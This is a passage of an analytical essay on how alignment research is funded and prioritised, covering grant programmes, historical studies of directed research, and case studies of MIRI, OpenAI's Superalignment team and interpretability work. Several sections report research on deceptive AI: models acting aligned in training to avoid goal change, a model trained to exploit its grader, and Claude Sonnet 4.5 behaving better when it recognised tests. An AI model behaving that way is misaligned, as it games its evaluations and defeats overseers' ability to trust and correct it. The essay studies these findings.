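Nine interviewees thought the field had relied too much on abstract arguments, and four made a similar complaint about its research. Hubinger defended the early theorists, saying they had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on, but by the time of the interview he too thought the best work was all empirical. Many interviewees criticised MIRI. McLean approached several people there, but nobody from MIRI took part, so the count leaves out the strongest supporters of theory.

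A few people objected to the questions because they thought the field already spent too much time on theories of impact. Richard Ngo said he could make up a theory of change for basic science but mostly tried not to, since it was "almost axiomatic that understanding things helps". He would presumably give high marks to good science in many of the survey's areas and distrust a ranking based on predicted benefits.

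### What funders pay for

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, an international research fund, in July 2025 with over £15 million. The institute's page *Our priority research areas* lists two goals for the fund.

The first is to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, which is roughly AI control, and the second is to design systems that don't try to.

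The Institute arranged its priority areas by academic discipline, roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, so that specialists could find questions suited to them. ResearchConnect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists cognitive science, interpretability, benchmark design, guarantees for reinforcement learning, and experiments on monitoring among them. The Institute describes some areas in more detail than others but warns applicants not to take this as a sign of importance, so the list, unlike the survey, is not a ranking.

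Applicants go through two stages. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* lists five criteria for the first: whether the proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team and its budget are likely to deliver. Shortlisted applicants then spend four weeks improving their proposals with an adviser from the programme, and a panel that excludes the adviser assesses the result. Each funder may also score proposals by its own criteria.

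Two of the criteria favour work with a foreseeable use. A feasible proposal has clearly defined objectives and expected outcomes, and an actionable one has tangible outputs. The fund also normally pays teams monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones. These requirements might be uncomfortable for someone with Ngo's view of science, or for a researcher who expects to work on the hard part for two years before understanding it.

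In practice the fund has still paid for a good deal of theory. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries, of which 101 reached the shortlist and 60 received grants. It describes three of the winners to illustrate the range:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is designing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them.
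- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

The survey areas closest to these projects ranked low. O'Brien and colleagues cite a paper by Bengio as an example of work on verifiable AI systems, which came 45th and had the most disagreement of any area. Mechanism design came 64th. Research on which solutions a training method tends to settle on came 75th, one place from the bottom. The matches between projects and areas are rough, and the Institute chose these projects to show variety, so they may not be typical of the other 57.

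However, a funder may agree with the experts about what matters and still leave a highly ranked area alone because companies already pay for it. OpenAI, which gave the fund £5.6 million, made a similar case, as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. It said that leading developers are best placed to do research that needs large models and a lot of computing power, while outside teams can explore ideas that don't fit any company's plans. It also wanted to support work that would still matter if today's main methods did not scale.

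In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first grants and promised a second round. But by August, applications were closed and the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said another such programme was unlikely in 2026, though the Institute still expected to offer other academic grants.

Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic funder that also contributes to the Alignment Project. Its 2026 call, as summarised in *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, asked for technical research to help people understand, predict and control risks from the most advanced AI. It offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to more than $5 million in another, for projects lasting one to three years. Prediction and control overlap with the top of the survey's ranking, but the call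 was broad enough to include many of the lower-ranked areas too.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, made a much more concentrated bet. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes its grant to Resolution, a new non-profit that aims either to reach higher confidence in alignment or to find out why it is hard. $108 million is certain, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. These conditions measure how quickly Resolution can use the money, not whether its research is working.

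According to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), Coefficient's chief executive called the $160 million commitment to Resolution "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". It is nearly five times the Alignment Project's total of £27 million and sixteen times the size of each $10 million investment in the survey. Resolution will pass on a small part of the money to other groups.

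### Does disagreement favour a spread of bets?

When experts disagree, whether a funder should support a bit of everything depends on how quickly extra money stops helping.

Suppose a funder has $30 million and is 70 per cent sure that today's methods will lead to very capable AI. If they do, only work on monitoring language models will help, and if they don't, only theory will. Suppose also that in either case the first $10 million spent on the kind of work that helps gives a 20 per cent chance of success, the second adds 10 percentage points and the third adds 5.

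| Monitoring | Theory | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million | nothing | 24.5% |
| $20 million | $10 million | 27% |
| $15 million | $15 million | 25% |
| $10 million | $20 million | 23% |
| nothing | $30 million | 10.5% |

The best of these choices is a mixture, but an equal split is barely better than putting everything into monitoring. A simple way for the funder to set the weights is to put each extra sum where it adds most. The third $10 million for monitoring would add 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points, while the first $10 million for theory would add 0.3 × 20 = 6.

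If every $10 million added the same 10 points, the funder should put everything into monitoring, which would give a 21 per cent chance of success. Moving $10 million to theory would lower that chance to 17 per cent. So in this example, uncertainty favours splitting the money only because returns diminish. Expert disagreement matters as evidence of how uncertain the funder should be.

On the original figures, the funder should put some money into theory unless they are more than 80 per cent sure that today's methods will scale. McLean's interviewees split seven to four (64 per cent) on a similar question. But McLean chose them partly for their diversity of opinion, so no one should adopt that figure as their own probability.

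A funder could also divide its money in proportion to each area's promise score in the survey. The top area would then get only about four and a half times as much as the bottom one, and embedded agency would get more than half as much as the top area. But the scores measure how strongly people agreed with two statements, so a respondent who thought one area was a hundred times more valuable than another could not express that.

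Funding the top ten areas would also be a poor way to diversify. Most of them involve testing or monitoring models, and many of the tests could fail together if models learned to recognise when they were being tested.

The Alignment Project's five criteria apply to each proposal separately. They don't cover whether the fund already supports something similar, or whether two projects would fail for the same reason. Unless the reviewers correct for this, the mix of projects it funds will depend partly on who happens to apply.

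Finally, the best choice depends on what others are doing. Suppose other funders in the example have already spent $20 million on monitoring and nothing on theory, and a new funder arrives with $10 million. The new funder also thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that only monitoring will help. It should still give the whole sum to theory, because $10 million would add 6 points there and 3.5 in monitoring. Working this out requires knowing how much others have spent on each area, which O'Brien and colleagues did not ask.

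## How have past plans and agendas turned out?

Funders who rely on other people's judgement want to know how good that judgement has been. Alignment research is too young to have much of a record, but people have argued since the 1960s about whether research is more useful when it is directed towards a practical goal. Researchers in three American studies tried to settle this by tracing successful inventions back to the research behind them, but they reached very different answers.

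### Tracing inventions back to research

The Department of Defense ran the first study, Project Hindsight, to learn what it had gained from its spending on research. Teams of military scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons and other pieces of equipment, including the Polaris missile, a cargo aircraft and two naval mines. For each one, they looked for knowledge that its predecessor had not used and traced it back to "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it. In *Science* in 1967, Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson classed 91 per cent of the 710 events as technology and 9 per cent as science. Only two events, or 0.3 per cent, came from undirected science, which is research done without a practical need in mind.

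The National Science Foundation, which pays for a lot of undirected research, commissioned a reply, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). It follows five innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a way of trapping unstable molecules in a solid for study. Its teams listed about 340 events and classed about 70 per cent of them as "non-mission" research, done to understand something rather than to apply it. Zach Pirtle and Jared Moore, who compared TRACES with the study it answered in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), use ferrites as an example. The ferrite history begins with crystal chemistry in 1895 and ends in the early 1950s, when manufacturers first used ferrites in computer memories.

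Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two medical researchers, worried that the government would apply Hindsight's lessons to medicine. They took the ten most important recent advances in treating the heart and lungs. According to Speaking of Research's *In defense of “The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science”* (2010), they went through 4,000 articles with the help of consultants and judged 2,500 of them essential. From these they picked 529 key articles, and in 1976 they reported that 41 per cent of those had no clinical aim when written.

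People more often quote another figure from Comroe and Dripps, that 62 per cent of the key articles were basic research. But their definition of basic research included any search for the mechanism behind an effect, even by a doctor hoping to treat a disease. At least a third of their basic articles (21 of the 62 percentage points) therefore had a clinical aim, and the 41 per cent figure is closer to what the other two studies counted.

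| Study | What it traced | Evidence | How far back it looked | Share from undirected research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight (1967) | 20 military systems | 710 events | To 1945 | 0.3% |
| TRACES (1968) | 5 innovations | About 340 events | To the 1850s | About 70% |
| Comroe and Dripps (1976) | 10 advances in heart and lung medicine | 529 key articles | No fixed limit | 41% |

The most obvious reason the studies conflict is how far back each one went. *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), the study's final report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, found that directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. Most of the weapons dated from less than 20 years after the 1945 cut-off, so much undirected research had no chance of counting.

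The TRACES figures allow an estimate of how much the cut-off date matters. Pirtle and Moore report that 70 per cent of the non-mission events happened more than 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38 per cent of the mission-oriented events. Out of every 100 events in TRACES, about 70 were non-mission, 20 were mission-oriented and 10 were development work. If the teams had ignored everything older than 20 years, they would have kept 21 non-mission events, about 12 mission-oriented ones and at most 10 from development, so the non-mission share would have fallen from 70 per cent to roughly half. With a ten-year limit, it would have been a little under 40 per cent. The cut-off date therefore explains a large part of the gap, but far from all of it.

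Hindsight also counted only knowledge that had not gone into the previous weapon. It excluded Newton's laws, for example, because earlier missiles had depended on them too. The two studies defined undirected research differently. Hindsight treated basic research as undirected only if it was not clearly part of a larger programme run by an agency with a practical mission, while TRACES went by the researcher's motive. A physicist's study of crystals, done out of curiosity but on a military contract, could count as undirected in TRACES but not in Hindsight. The studies also chose different cases. Hindsight looked at improved versions of established weapons, while TRACES looked at new inventions, which are likely to be closer to their scientific origins.

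Pirtle and Moore defend Hindsight's 20-year limit by pointing out that events became rarer towards the start of that period, where critics would have expected more of them. This is a fair point, but it doesn't rule out an earlier wave of research, and in TRACES the non-mission events peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Pirtle and Moore conclude that the two studies are complementary, because basic science may matter a lot for the first version of a technology and much less for later improvements.

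Counting events also treats them all as equally important. The transistor was one of the few Hindsight events that came from basic science, as Pirtle and Moore note. Isenson, who directed the study, thought it unlikely that people who only wanted a smaller, tougher amplifier could have invented the transistor without knowing wave mechanics or the theory of electrons in solids. This complicates Wentworth's account of the solid-state amplifier. Better instruments and purer materials were probably robust bottlenecks in 1940, but the inventors also used theory from physicists who had not been trying to build an amplifier.

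The medical study has a more fundamental problem. Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, tried to repeat it for the intensive care of newborn babies and concluded that the method, as Comroe and Dripps had described it, was "not repeatable, reliable or valid". Using publication databases instead, they classed between 2 and 21 per cent of the research behind five advances as basic. They also warned readers not to make too much of these figures.

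None of the studies can show how often undirected research proves useful, because each one started from a success. Suppose that undirected projects produced 70 of the 100 events behind an invention and directed projects produced the other 30. If there were 7,000 undirected projects and 300 directed ones, a directed project was ten times as likely to be useful. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Research Funding as an Investment* (1986), written for the US Congress, makes the related point that economists can estimate the average return on past research, but that this gives little guidance about the return on the next dollar.

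Hindsight's findings about planning have attracted less attention than its percentages but are arguably more useful. The military started developing the Bullpup and Lance missiles and the C-141 cargo aircraft after being assured that the necessary knowledge already existed, but it didn't. About 41 per cent of the events behind Lance happened after development had begun. Isenson's explanation was that engineers judge a proposed system by extrapolating from their experience, and they have to extrapolate further for more advanced systems. An AI company makes the same kind of judgement when it starts a training run expecting its safety methods to work on the new model.

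Isenson also looked at some important scientific contributions from outside the circle of recognised experts. In those cases, the researcher's peers had disagreed sharply about the approach's merit, and the researcher had left the group and found new funding. Isenson concluded that every field needs several independent sources of funding. A ranking based on experts' average ratings, like the one by O'Brien and colleagues, would tend to put such an approach near the bottom. But Hindsight followed only ideas that ended up in weapons, so nobody knows how many researchers broke away from their peers and turned out to be wrong.

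The science used in the most weapons, such as information theory and transistor technology, was mostly independent of any particular weapon. But the people who guided it knew in detail what problems the design engineers faced. This suggests a compromise between planned and unplanned research, in which scientists work on fundamentals while staying in close contact with people who have a practical problem.

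### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

MIRI also wanted to do fundamental research for a practical purpose, but it had no engineers to talk to because nobody was yet building the machines it was worried about. Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out its agenda in 2014. They argued that nobody could describe how to build a highly capable AI with the right goals, even with unlimited computing power. They contrasted this with chess, where Claude Shannon had described in 1950 a procedure that would play perfectly on an infinitely fast computer. No real computer could run it, but programmers then knew what they were trying to approximate. MIRI wanted something similar for aligned AI, and it wanted to start early because theoretical work is hard to speed up.

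Its best-known result is *logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Under this assumption, a reasoner could not be 10 per cent sure that a very remote digit of π is a 7, because the digit follows from the definition of π. But real reasoners, including an AI trying to predict what a smarter successor will do, have to guess at facts they have not had time to work out.

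Garrabrant and his colleagues modelled the reasoner as a market that sells tickets on statements. A ticket pays 1 if its statement turns out to be true, and its price, between 0 and 1, is the reasoner's probability for that statement. A trader *exploits* the market if their possible winnings grow without limit while their possible losses stay bounded. The market is a *logical inductor* if no trader using a reasonably fast program can exploit it.

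Suppose the market keeps charging 0.15 for tickets that each pay 1 if a particular distant digit of π is a 7. A trader who sells one ticket per digit has to pay out about a tenth of the time, for an average profit of 0.05 a ticket. After 10,000 digits the trader is about 500 ahead, and the profit would keep growing. A logical inductor therefore has to learn to charge about 0.10, long before anyone can calculate the digits.

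The paper gives an algorithm that meets this condition. The paper also proves that many other good properties follow from the condition. For example, the reasoner learns to trust its own later, better-informed beliefs. However, the algorithm is far too slow to run on anything interesting, and the paper doesn't explain how to give an AI any particular goal.

Opinions about MIRI's research varied even within one funder. In 2016 Open Philanthropy's advisers were unimpressed by MIRI's papers, and the funder published its reservations alongside a $500,000 grant. The following year it granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outside machine-learning researcher had reviewed the work on logical induction very favourably. Carlsmith describes this difficulty in judging work that no experiment can check. Readers could verify the paper's proofs but could only offer opinions on whether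 the theorem made the world safer.

From 2017, MIRI put much of its effort into a second line of research, looking for new foundations for AI that would make a system's reasoning understandable from the start. It kept most of the details secret in case they helped people build more powerful AI. In December 2020 its leaders announced that this research had largely failed, meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as MIRI's main effort. The announcement was about this newer, secret work, though people often take it as a verdict on the 2014 agenda. Garrabrant and others continued with the older theory, and in 2021 he published a new mathematical account of cause and time.

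MIRI's secrecy meant that other researchers learned an approach had failed but not how or why, so they could not avoid the same mistakes or tell whether MIRI had given up too early. Steinhardt advises researchers to find out whether a whole approach is impossible or only one version of it, but nobody outside MIRI could do that in this case.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that its priorities were now policy first, public communication second and research third. It wanted governments to agree to stop the development of AI smarter than people. Its leaders had come to believe that alignment research was progressing much too slowly to be ready in time. They had also found officials and the public more willing to listen than expected after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. MIRI's agent foundations researchers left later that year.

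The change follows quite naturally from MIRI's original reasoning, even though it looks like an admission that the strategy was wrong. MIRI had always thought the theory would take a long time. When its leaders decided there was not enough time left, they could either find a quicker approach or ask for more time, and they didn't think any of the quicker approaches would work. The treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues came out of this decision.

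Critics think MIRI focused on the wrong kind of AI. Its theorems are about idealised agents with explicit goals, but companies built large neural networks whose goals, if they have any, nobody wrote down. MIRI did plan a machine learning programme in 2016, but shelved it a year later when two of the main researchers stopped working on it.

Defenders of MIRI's work can point to its influence on what other people study. A 2015 paper by Soares, Yudkowsky and two co-authors introduced "corrigibility" as a research problem and showed that some simple ways of getting an AI to accept shutdown don't work. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper that Garrabrant co-wrote, described how a model might behave well in training just to avoid having its goals changed. Researchers who now test models for scheming are looking for roughly this behaviour. So MIRI may have been better at finding problems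 than at solving them. Other people might have noticed the same problems a few years later, when there were models to experiment on, and by Bostrom's standard the value of MIRI's work is whatever the world gained from having it sooner.

MIRI's leaders see its lack of success as a sign that the field is far from a solution. A critic could reply that it is only evidence about MIRI's methods. MIRI's record does little to settle the disagreement, because its lack of success would be expected under either explanation.

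### OpenAI's Superalignment programme

OpenAI's plan was almost the opposite of MIRI's. In July 2023 Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, announced a team that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then.

The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then run it on a huge scale and leave the remaining work on alignment to it. To trust this system, the team would need ways to train it on tasks that people struggle to evaluate. The team would also search the system for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to check that its methods caught them.

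Soares and Yudkowsky objected to using relatively unaligned AI to align AI. They argued that if people can't tell whether an alignment proposal is sound, having a machine produce thousands of them doesn't help, and a misaligned machine could produce ones that only look sound. Leike argued that checking work is usually easier than doing it, and that the first systems able to help would be too weak to be very dangerous. The disagreement is largely about what alignment research is like. An automated researcher's work is fairly easy to check when it involves improving a score or running an experiment, but in conceptual work people may be no better at spotting a machine's mistakes than their own.

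The team's main early result was *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in which weak models supervised stronger ones. Its central measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here "student" is the strong model's score after training on the weak model's labels, "supervisor" is the weak model's score, and "ceiling" is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the supervisor is 60, the ceiling is 90 and the student is 84, the PGR is (84 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) = 0.8. With the best method, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80 per cent of the gap on ordinary language tasks.

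The results were much worse on the task closest to the real problem, predicting which answers people will prefer. OpenAI trains ChatGPT using a reward model that makes these predictions. When a weak model supervised a stronger one on this task, the simple method usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap, or a score of 63 in the example above. So the paper showed that the effect exists and that researchers can study it, but not that the plan would work.

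The team had less than a year to build on this. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Several people familiar with the team told the magazine *Fortune* that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. In August he described the pledge as at least 20 per cent for safety work across the whole company, although OpenAI had originally made it to a single team.

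Even the original promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's capacity started at 1 unit and doubled every year, it would have 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 unit-years over the four years. A fifth of the first year's capacity, used for all four years, would be 0.8 unit-years, or about 5 per cent of the total. OpenAI also never explained how outsiders could check whether it was keeping the promise.

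None of this was a technical reason to abandon the plan, and Leike didn't. Later in May 2024 he joined Anthropic to work on roughly the same agenda: scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research. Some of his former colleagues stayed at OpenAI and published further results over the summer, including a model that finds mistakes in code written by ChatGPT, which human reviewers could use to catch more errors.

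The theory of change required the company to keep supporting the team when other projects wanted the same computers, and this step, which had nothing to do with research, failed. Wentworth warns against plans that depend on what a "we" will do. Sutskever and Leike had better reason than most to think they could speak for the company, since Sutskever was on its board when the programme began. The four-year deadline is not until July 2027, and people can now test directly whether AI can do this kind of research.

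### The change of direction in interpretability

Interpretability is the only one of the three cases in which an experiment led researchers to change their priorities. Researchers originally pursued it because a deceptive model could pass every test of its behaviour but would have more trouble hiding the computation behind it. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) proposed that researchers could break a network down into "features", which represent things such as curves or dog heads, and "circuits", which combine simple features into more complex ones. If this worked for a whole model, people could inspect the model for dangerous goals much as a programmer reads code.

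Single neurons turned out to be bad units of analysis, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic offered an explanation they called superposition. A network can store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, which is a particular pattern of activity across many neurons. The features interfere little with each other as long as only a few are active at a time.

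A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, tries to recover these directions. It takes a list of numbers *x*, the network's activity at some point, and rebuilds it as a sum of a few directions *d*ᵢ, each with a strength *f*ᵢ that is zero or more:

x̂ = b + Σ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ

Here *b* is a constant. In the usual version, training reduces the following quantity:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term penalises inaccurate copies, and the second penalises using many features at once. A higher λ gives fewer active features, which tend to be easier to interpret, but a less accurate copy.

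Striking early results came in May 2024, when Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in pictures and in text in several languages. When researchers turned that feature up, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer and sometimes claimed to be the bridge.

A month later, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, some of whom had been on the Superalignment team, trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. But the SAE evidently missed much of what GPT-4 uses to predict text. When they replaced part of the model's activity with the SAE's copy, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

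Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, then tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were not in the training examples. The team compared SAEs with a much simpler tool, a linear probe like the lie detector in the earlier example. If SAEs had found the concepts the network really uses, a few features should have captured "this user wants to do harm" and worked better than a probe on unfamiliar prompts.

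In March 2025 the team reported that SAEs had not outperformed the probe, which was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a small number of SAE features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, and training SAEs on more suitable data only slightly narrowed the gap. The team decided to make basic research on SAEs a lower priority. Another group had recently compared SAEs with simpler methods on 113 datasets and had also found no consistent advantage for SAEs.

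The obvious defence of SAEs is that a probe can detect only what its makers already have examples of. People can detect harmful prompts without an SAE because they can collect and label examples. Researchers hoped SAEs would reveal things nobody had thought to look for, and the DeepMind team agreed that SAEs might still be useful for exploring a model.

Anthropic ran an experiment closer to this use. It trained a model to have a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that graded it, and asked four teams to work out what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data all succeeded, with SAEs among their tools. The fourth could only talk to the model and failed. This supports giving auditors more access, but it is weaker evidence that SAEs are useful, since searching the training data was also very effective and auditors of a real model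 would have no guarantee that there was something to find.

In December 2025 Nanda and his colleagues published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which turned what they had learned into a general policy. They no longer aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks. Instead they would choose a problem that matters for safety, find a task on existing models to measure their progress, and use the simplest method that works, even if it involves no interpretability. They still allowed open-ended exploration, but with a time limit.

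One of their examples came from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025. The model often remarked that it was probably in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Some of its good behaviour had therefore depended on recognising the tests, which would have been hard to establish just by reading its answers. The researchers did not need to understand the whole network to learn this.

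Gao replied within days with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which argued that fully understanding networks is still worth attempting because an explanation of how a model works should hold up better in new situations than a tool that merely works on current ones. He had also changed his method. A few weeks earlier, he and his colleagues at OpenAI had reported training small language models in which almost all the connection weights were zero. The circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the matching mark, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers could check a circuit by switching off everything else and testing whether the model could still do the task.

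Such models are very inefficient to train and tiny compared with the ones people worry about. This work would look poor by the DeepMind team's standard because it doesn't help with any current safety problem. Gao's defenders could cite Lehman and Stanley's maze experiment, in which a program that rewarded visible progress towards the goal almost never reached it. Nanda's side could reply that the field spent several years and a lot of money on SAEs before anybody thoroughly checked whether they beat a simple probe, and that an early practical test would have been cheap.

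Both points are reasonable, and which matters more depends on how much time is left. Nanda had argued earlier in 2025 that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI and should be one safeguard among several. Anthropic was more hopeful, and in April 2025 Amodei set the goal of interpretability reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. The company's comments on interpretability when it retired its alignment goal in October 2026 do not suggest that the 2027 goal is close.

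### What three cases can show

These three cases can't support a general rule, such as that theory fails, that companies break promises or that researchers should test their tools sooner. All three are famous, and in each the people involved publicly announced a change. An agenda that quietly runs out of money leaves much less of a written record, and one that is going well has no reason to announce a change of direction. Hindsight had the opposite bias, because it examined only research that had succeeded.

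There is also no control group, so nobody knows what MIRI's researchers would have achieved if they had spent those years experimenting on neural networks, or what the Superalignment team would have found with the computing power it was promised. Other research groups are poor controls because they had different staff and funding.

Even if all three count as failures, they are only weak evidence against funding similar agendas, because alignment researchers expect most ambitious attempts to fail. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that ambitious agendas each have a 10 per cent chance of success and that they have no chance at all. If the chance is 10 per cent, three in a row will still fail 73 per cent of the time (0.9³), so three failures should raise this person's probability that such agendas never work from 50 per cent to only about 58 per cent.

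A failed agenda may not count against the strategy that led to it. MIRI could have been right that alignment needed new theory and wrong about which theory. OpenAI's programme lost its staff and never got the promised computing power, so its strategy was hardly tried. DeepMind's result is more informative because the team compared SAEs with a simple alternative on a task it had chosen for the purpose. But the result counts against only one tool for understanding networks, and leaves open whether understanding them is necessary.

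## How do timelines and automated research change the priorities?

An interpretability team with twenty years to work can try to understand whole networks, while a team with two years probably needs tools that already do something useful. Nobody knows which situation they are in. One sensible way to choose between projects is to multiply the probability of each situation by the good a project would do in it, then add up the results for each project.

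Suppose project S, a monitoring tool, adds 4 units of safety if timelines are short. If they are long it adds nothing, because better tools will have replaced it. Project L, a piece of theory, adds 1.5 units if timelines are long and nothing if they are short. If *p* is the chance of short timelines, S is worth 4*p* and L is worth 1.5(1 − *p*). S is the better choice when

4*p* > 1.5(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1.5/5.5 ≈ 27 per cent

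Someone who thinks long timelines are twice as likely as short ones should therefore still choose S.

Some of the dates organisations published in 2026 are very near. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, and in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did not delay it. But OpenAI's date is a target rather than a forecast, and both organisations expect faster progress than many other people do. A well-informed researcher could put *p* above or below 27 per cent.

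The values of 4 and 1.5 matter as much as *p*, and work aimed at short timelines may do more good per hour. If AI arrives late, many more people will have worked on alignment by then, and they can do what today's researchers leave undone. Experiments on current models are also more informative about systems that resemble them. Carlsmith is particularly worried that AI could speed up capabilities research while alignment still depends on a few slow humans, who would run out of time unless developers held back.

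Other researchers reach the opposite conclusion because they also consider how hard alignment might be. They think companies will probably manage it anyway if it is easy, and they expect to fail whatever they do if it is hard and AI arrives soon. They would therefore rather prepare for a world in which alignment is hard but there is time to work on it. They would study how an AI's internal workings change as it becomes more capable. As a backup, they would design narrow systems that could make the world safer even if nobody had a theory of how those workings change.

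In the example, suppose alignment is too hard for S to help in half of the short-timeline worlds. S then adds only 2 units on average, and *p* has to be above 43 per cent for S to beat L. However, short-timeline worlds where alignment is hard may not be hopeless, because governments might stop the most dangerous projects if researchers could show in time how hard the problem was.

### Work that is useful either way

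In *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), Holly Elmore recommends avoiding most of this calculation by choosing work that is worth doing whenever advanced AI arrives. Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause development of the most advanced models. She argues that someone's project is probably too fragile if every new forecast changes what they should do.

Suppose project R adds 2 units if timelines are short and 1 if they are long:

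| Chance of short timelines | S | L | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 1.35 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

R is the best choice only when the chance of short timelines is between 20 and 33 per cent. Outside that range, a specialised project does more good on average. Robust work is most attractive to people who are unsure, or who could not easily change projects if they turned out to be wrong.

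Elmore also describes the common mistake of treating the median forecast as a deadline and giving up anything that would peak later. Suppose a campaign does 1 unit of good in its first year, 2 in its second, 3 in its third and 4 in its fourth, while a quicker project does 2 units every year. If dangerous AI arrives after two years, the quicker project does more good, by 4 units to 3. If it arrives after four years, the campaign does more, by 10 to 8. If the two cases are equally likely, the campaign averages 6.5 units against 6, but somebody who planned only for the two-year case would have dropped it.

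The commenter tlevin agreed that people plan too much around a single year but strongly disagreed that they already know enough about timelines. Donors have to decide when to spend their money, and students have to decide whether a doctorate would take too long. The value of technical research also depends on how closely the most important models will resemble today's. Another commenter, Benjamin Todd, thought people could gain about ten times as much influence by investing in their careers or building organisations into the 2030s. If so, waiting would be worthwhile as long as the chance of being in time was above one in ten.

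Even a campaign for a pause may depend on timing. David Kristoffersson asked Elmore about the argument that pushing for a pause too early could spoil the chance of getting one when AI is improving fastest. She replied that trying to time the push was too clever, and that people need to have heard of the idea before a crisis makes them want it.

### Should measuring the difficulty come first?

The choice between S and L depended partly on how hard alignment is. Karnofsky wanted more people to work on that question, and some people think it should come before anything else. They express the difficulty as the number of years it would take to build AGI if everybody waited until they were more than 95 per cent confident that it was safe, divided by the number of years it will take as things are going now. Somebody who considers alignment trivial would put this ratio close to 1. The leading companies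 seem to be planning for a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.5, and many people at MIRI would say 2 or more.

The size of the ratio would change the order of almost all the other priorities. If AGI is otherwise four years away, a ratio of 1.2 means a delay of about ten months, which a few companies might agree to among themselves. A ratio of 2 means a delay of four years, which would almost certainly require governments to act. In that case, improving the safety training of next year's models would matter much less than gathering evidence that could persuade governments.

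Measuring how hard alignment is may also be easier than solving it. Researchers could turn their competing intuitions about the difficulty into predictions about small systems, then try to produce the failures they fear, such as a small version of Soares's sharp left turn. Officials might take a clear demonstration of such a failure more seriously than an argument.

But it may not be possible to measure the difficulty of alignment in advance. People can correct models weaker than they are, so a method might fail only when models become too capable for people to judge. Researchers could instead solve the easy problems first and watch how quickly the work gets harder, but this is informative only if the difficulty rises smoothly, and a single missing idea could still block further progress after years of steady work.

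It is hard to measure how well aligned even an existing model is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that nobody can test a model in every situation, so the company relies on proxies, and that evidence good enough for one generation may not be good enough for the next. In one study, models that reasoned a lot about how they were being evaluated obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though OpenAI had reason to expect the opposite. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models, but they don't show how hard it would be to align a much more capable one.

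The tests are therefore likely to give clearer evidence that alignment is hard than that it is easy. A convincing failure would be a good reason to think it is hard, whereas a series of successes could mean that it is easy or that the tests came too early. This is a reason to pay people to look for failures, but other work should not have to wait for their results.

### What automated researchers have done so far

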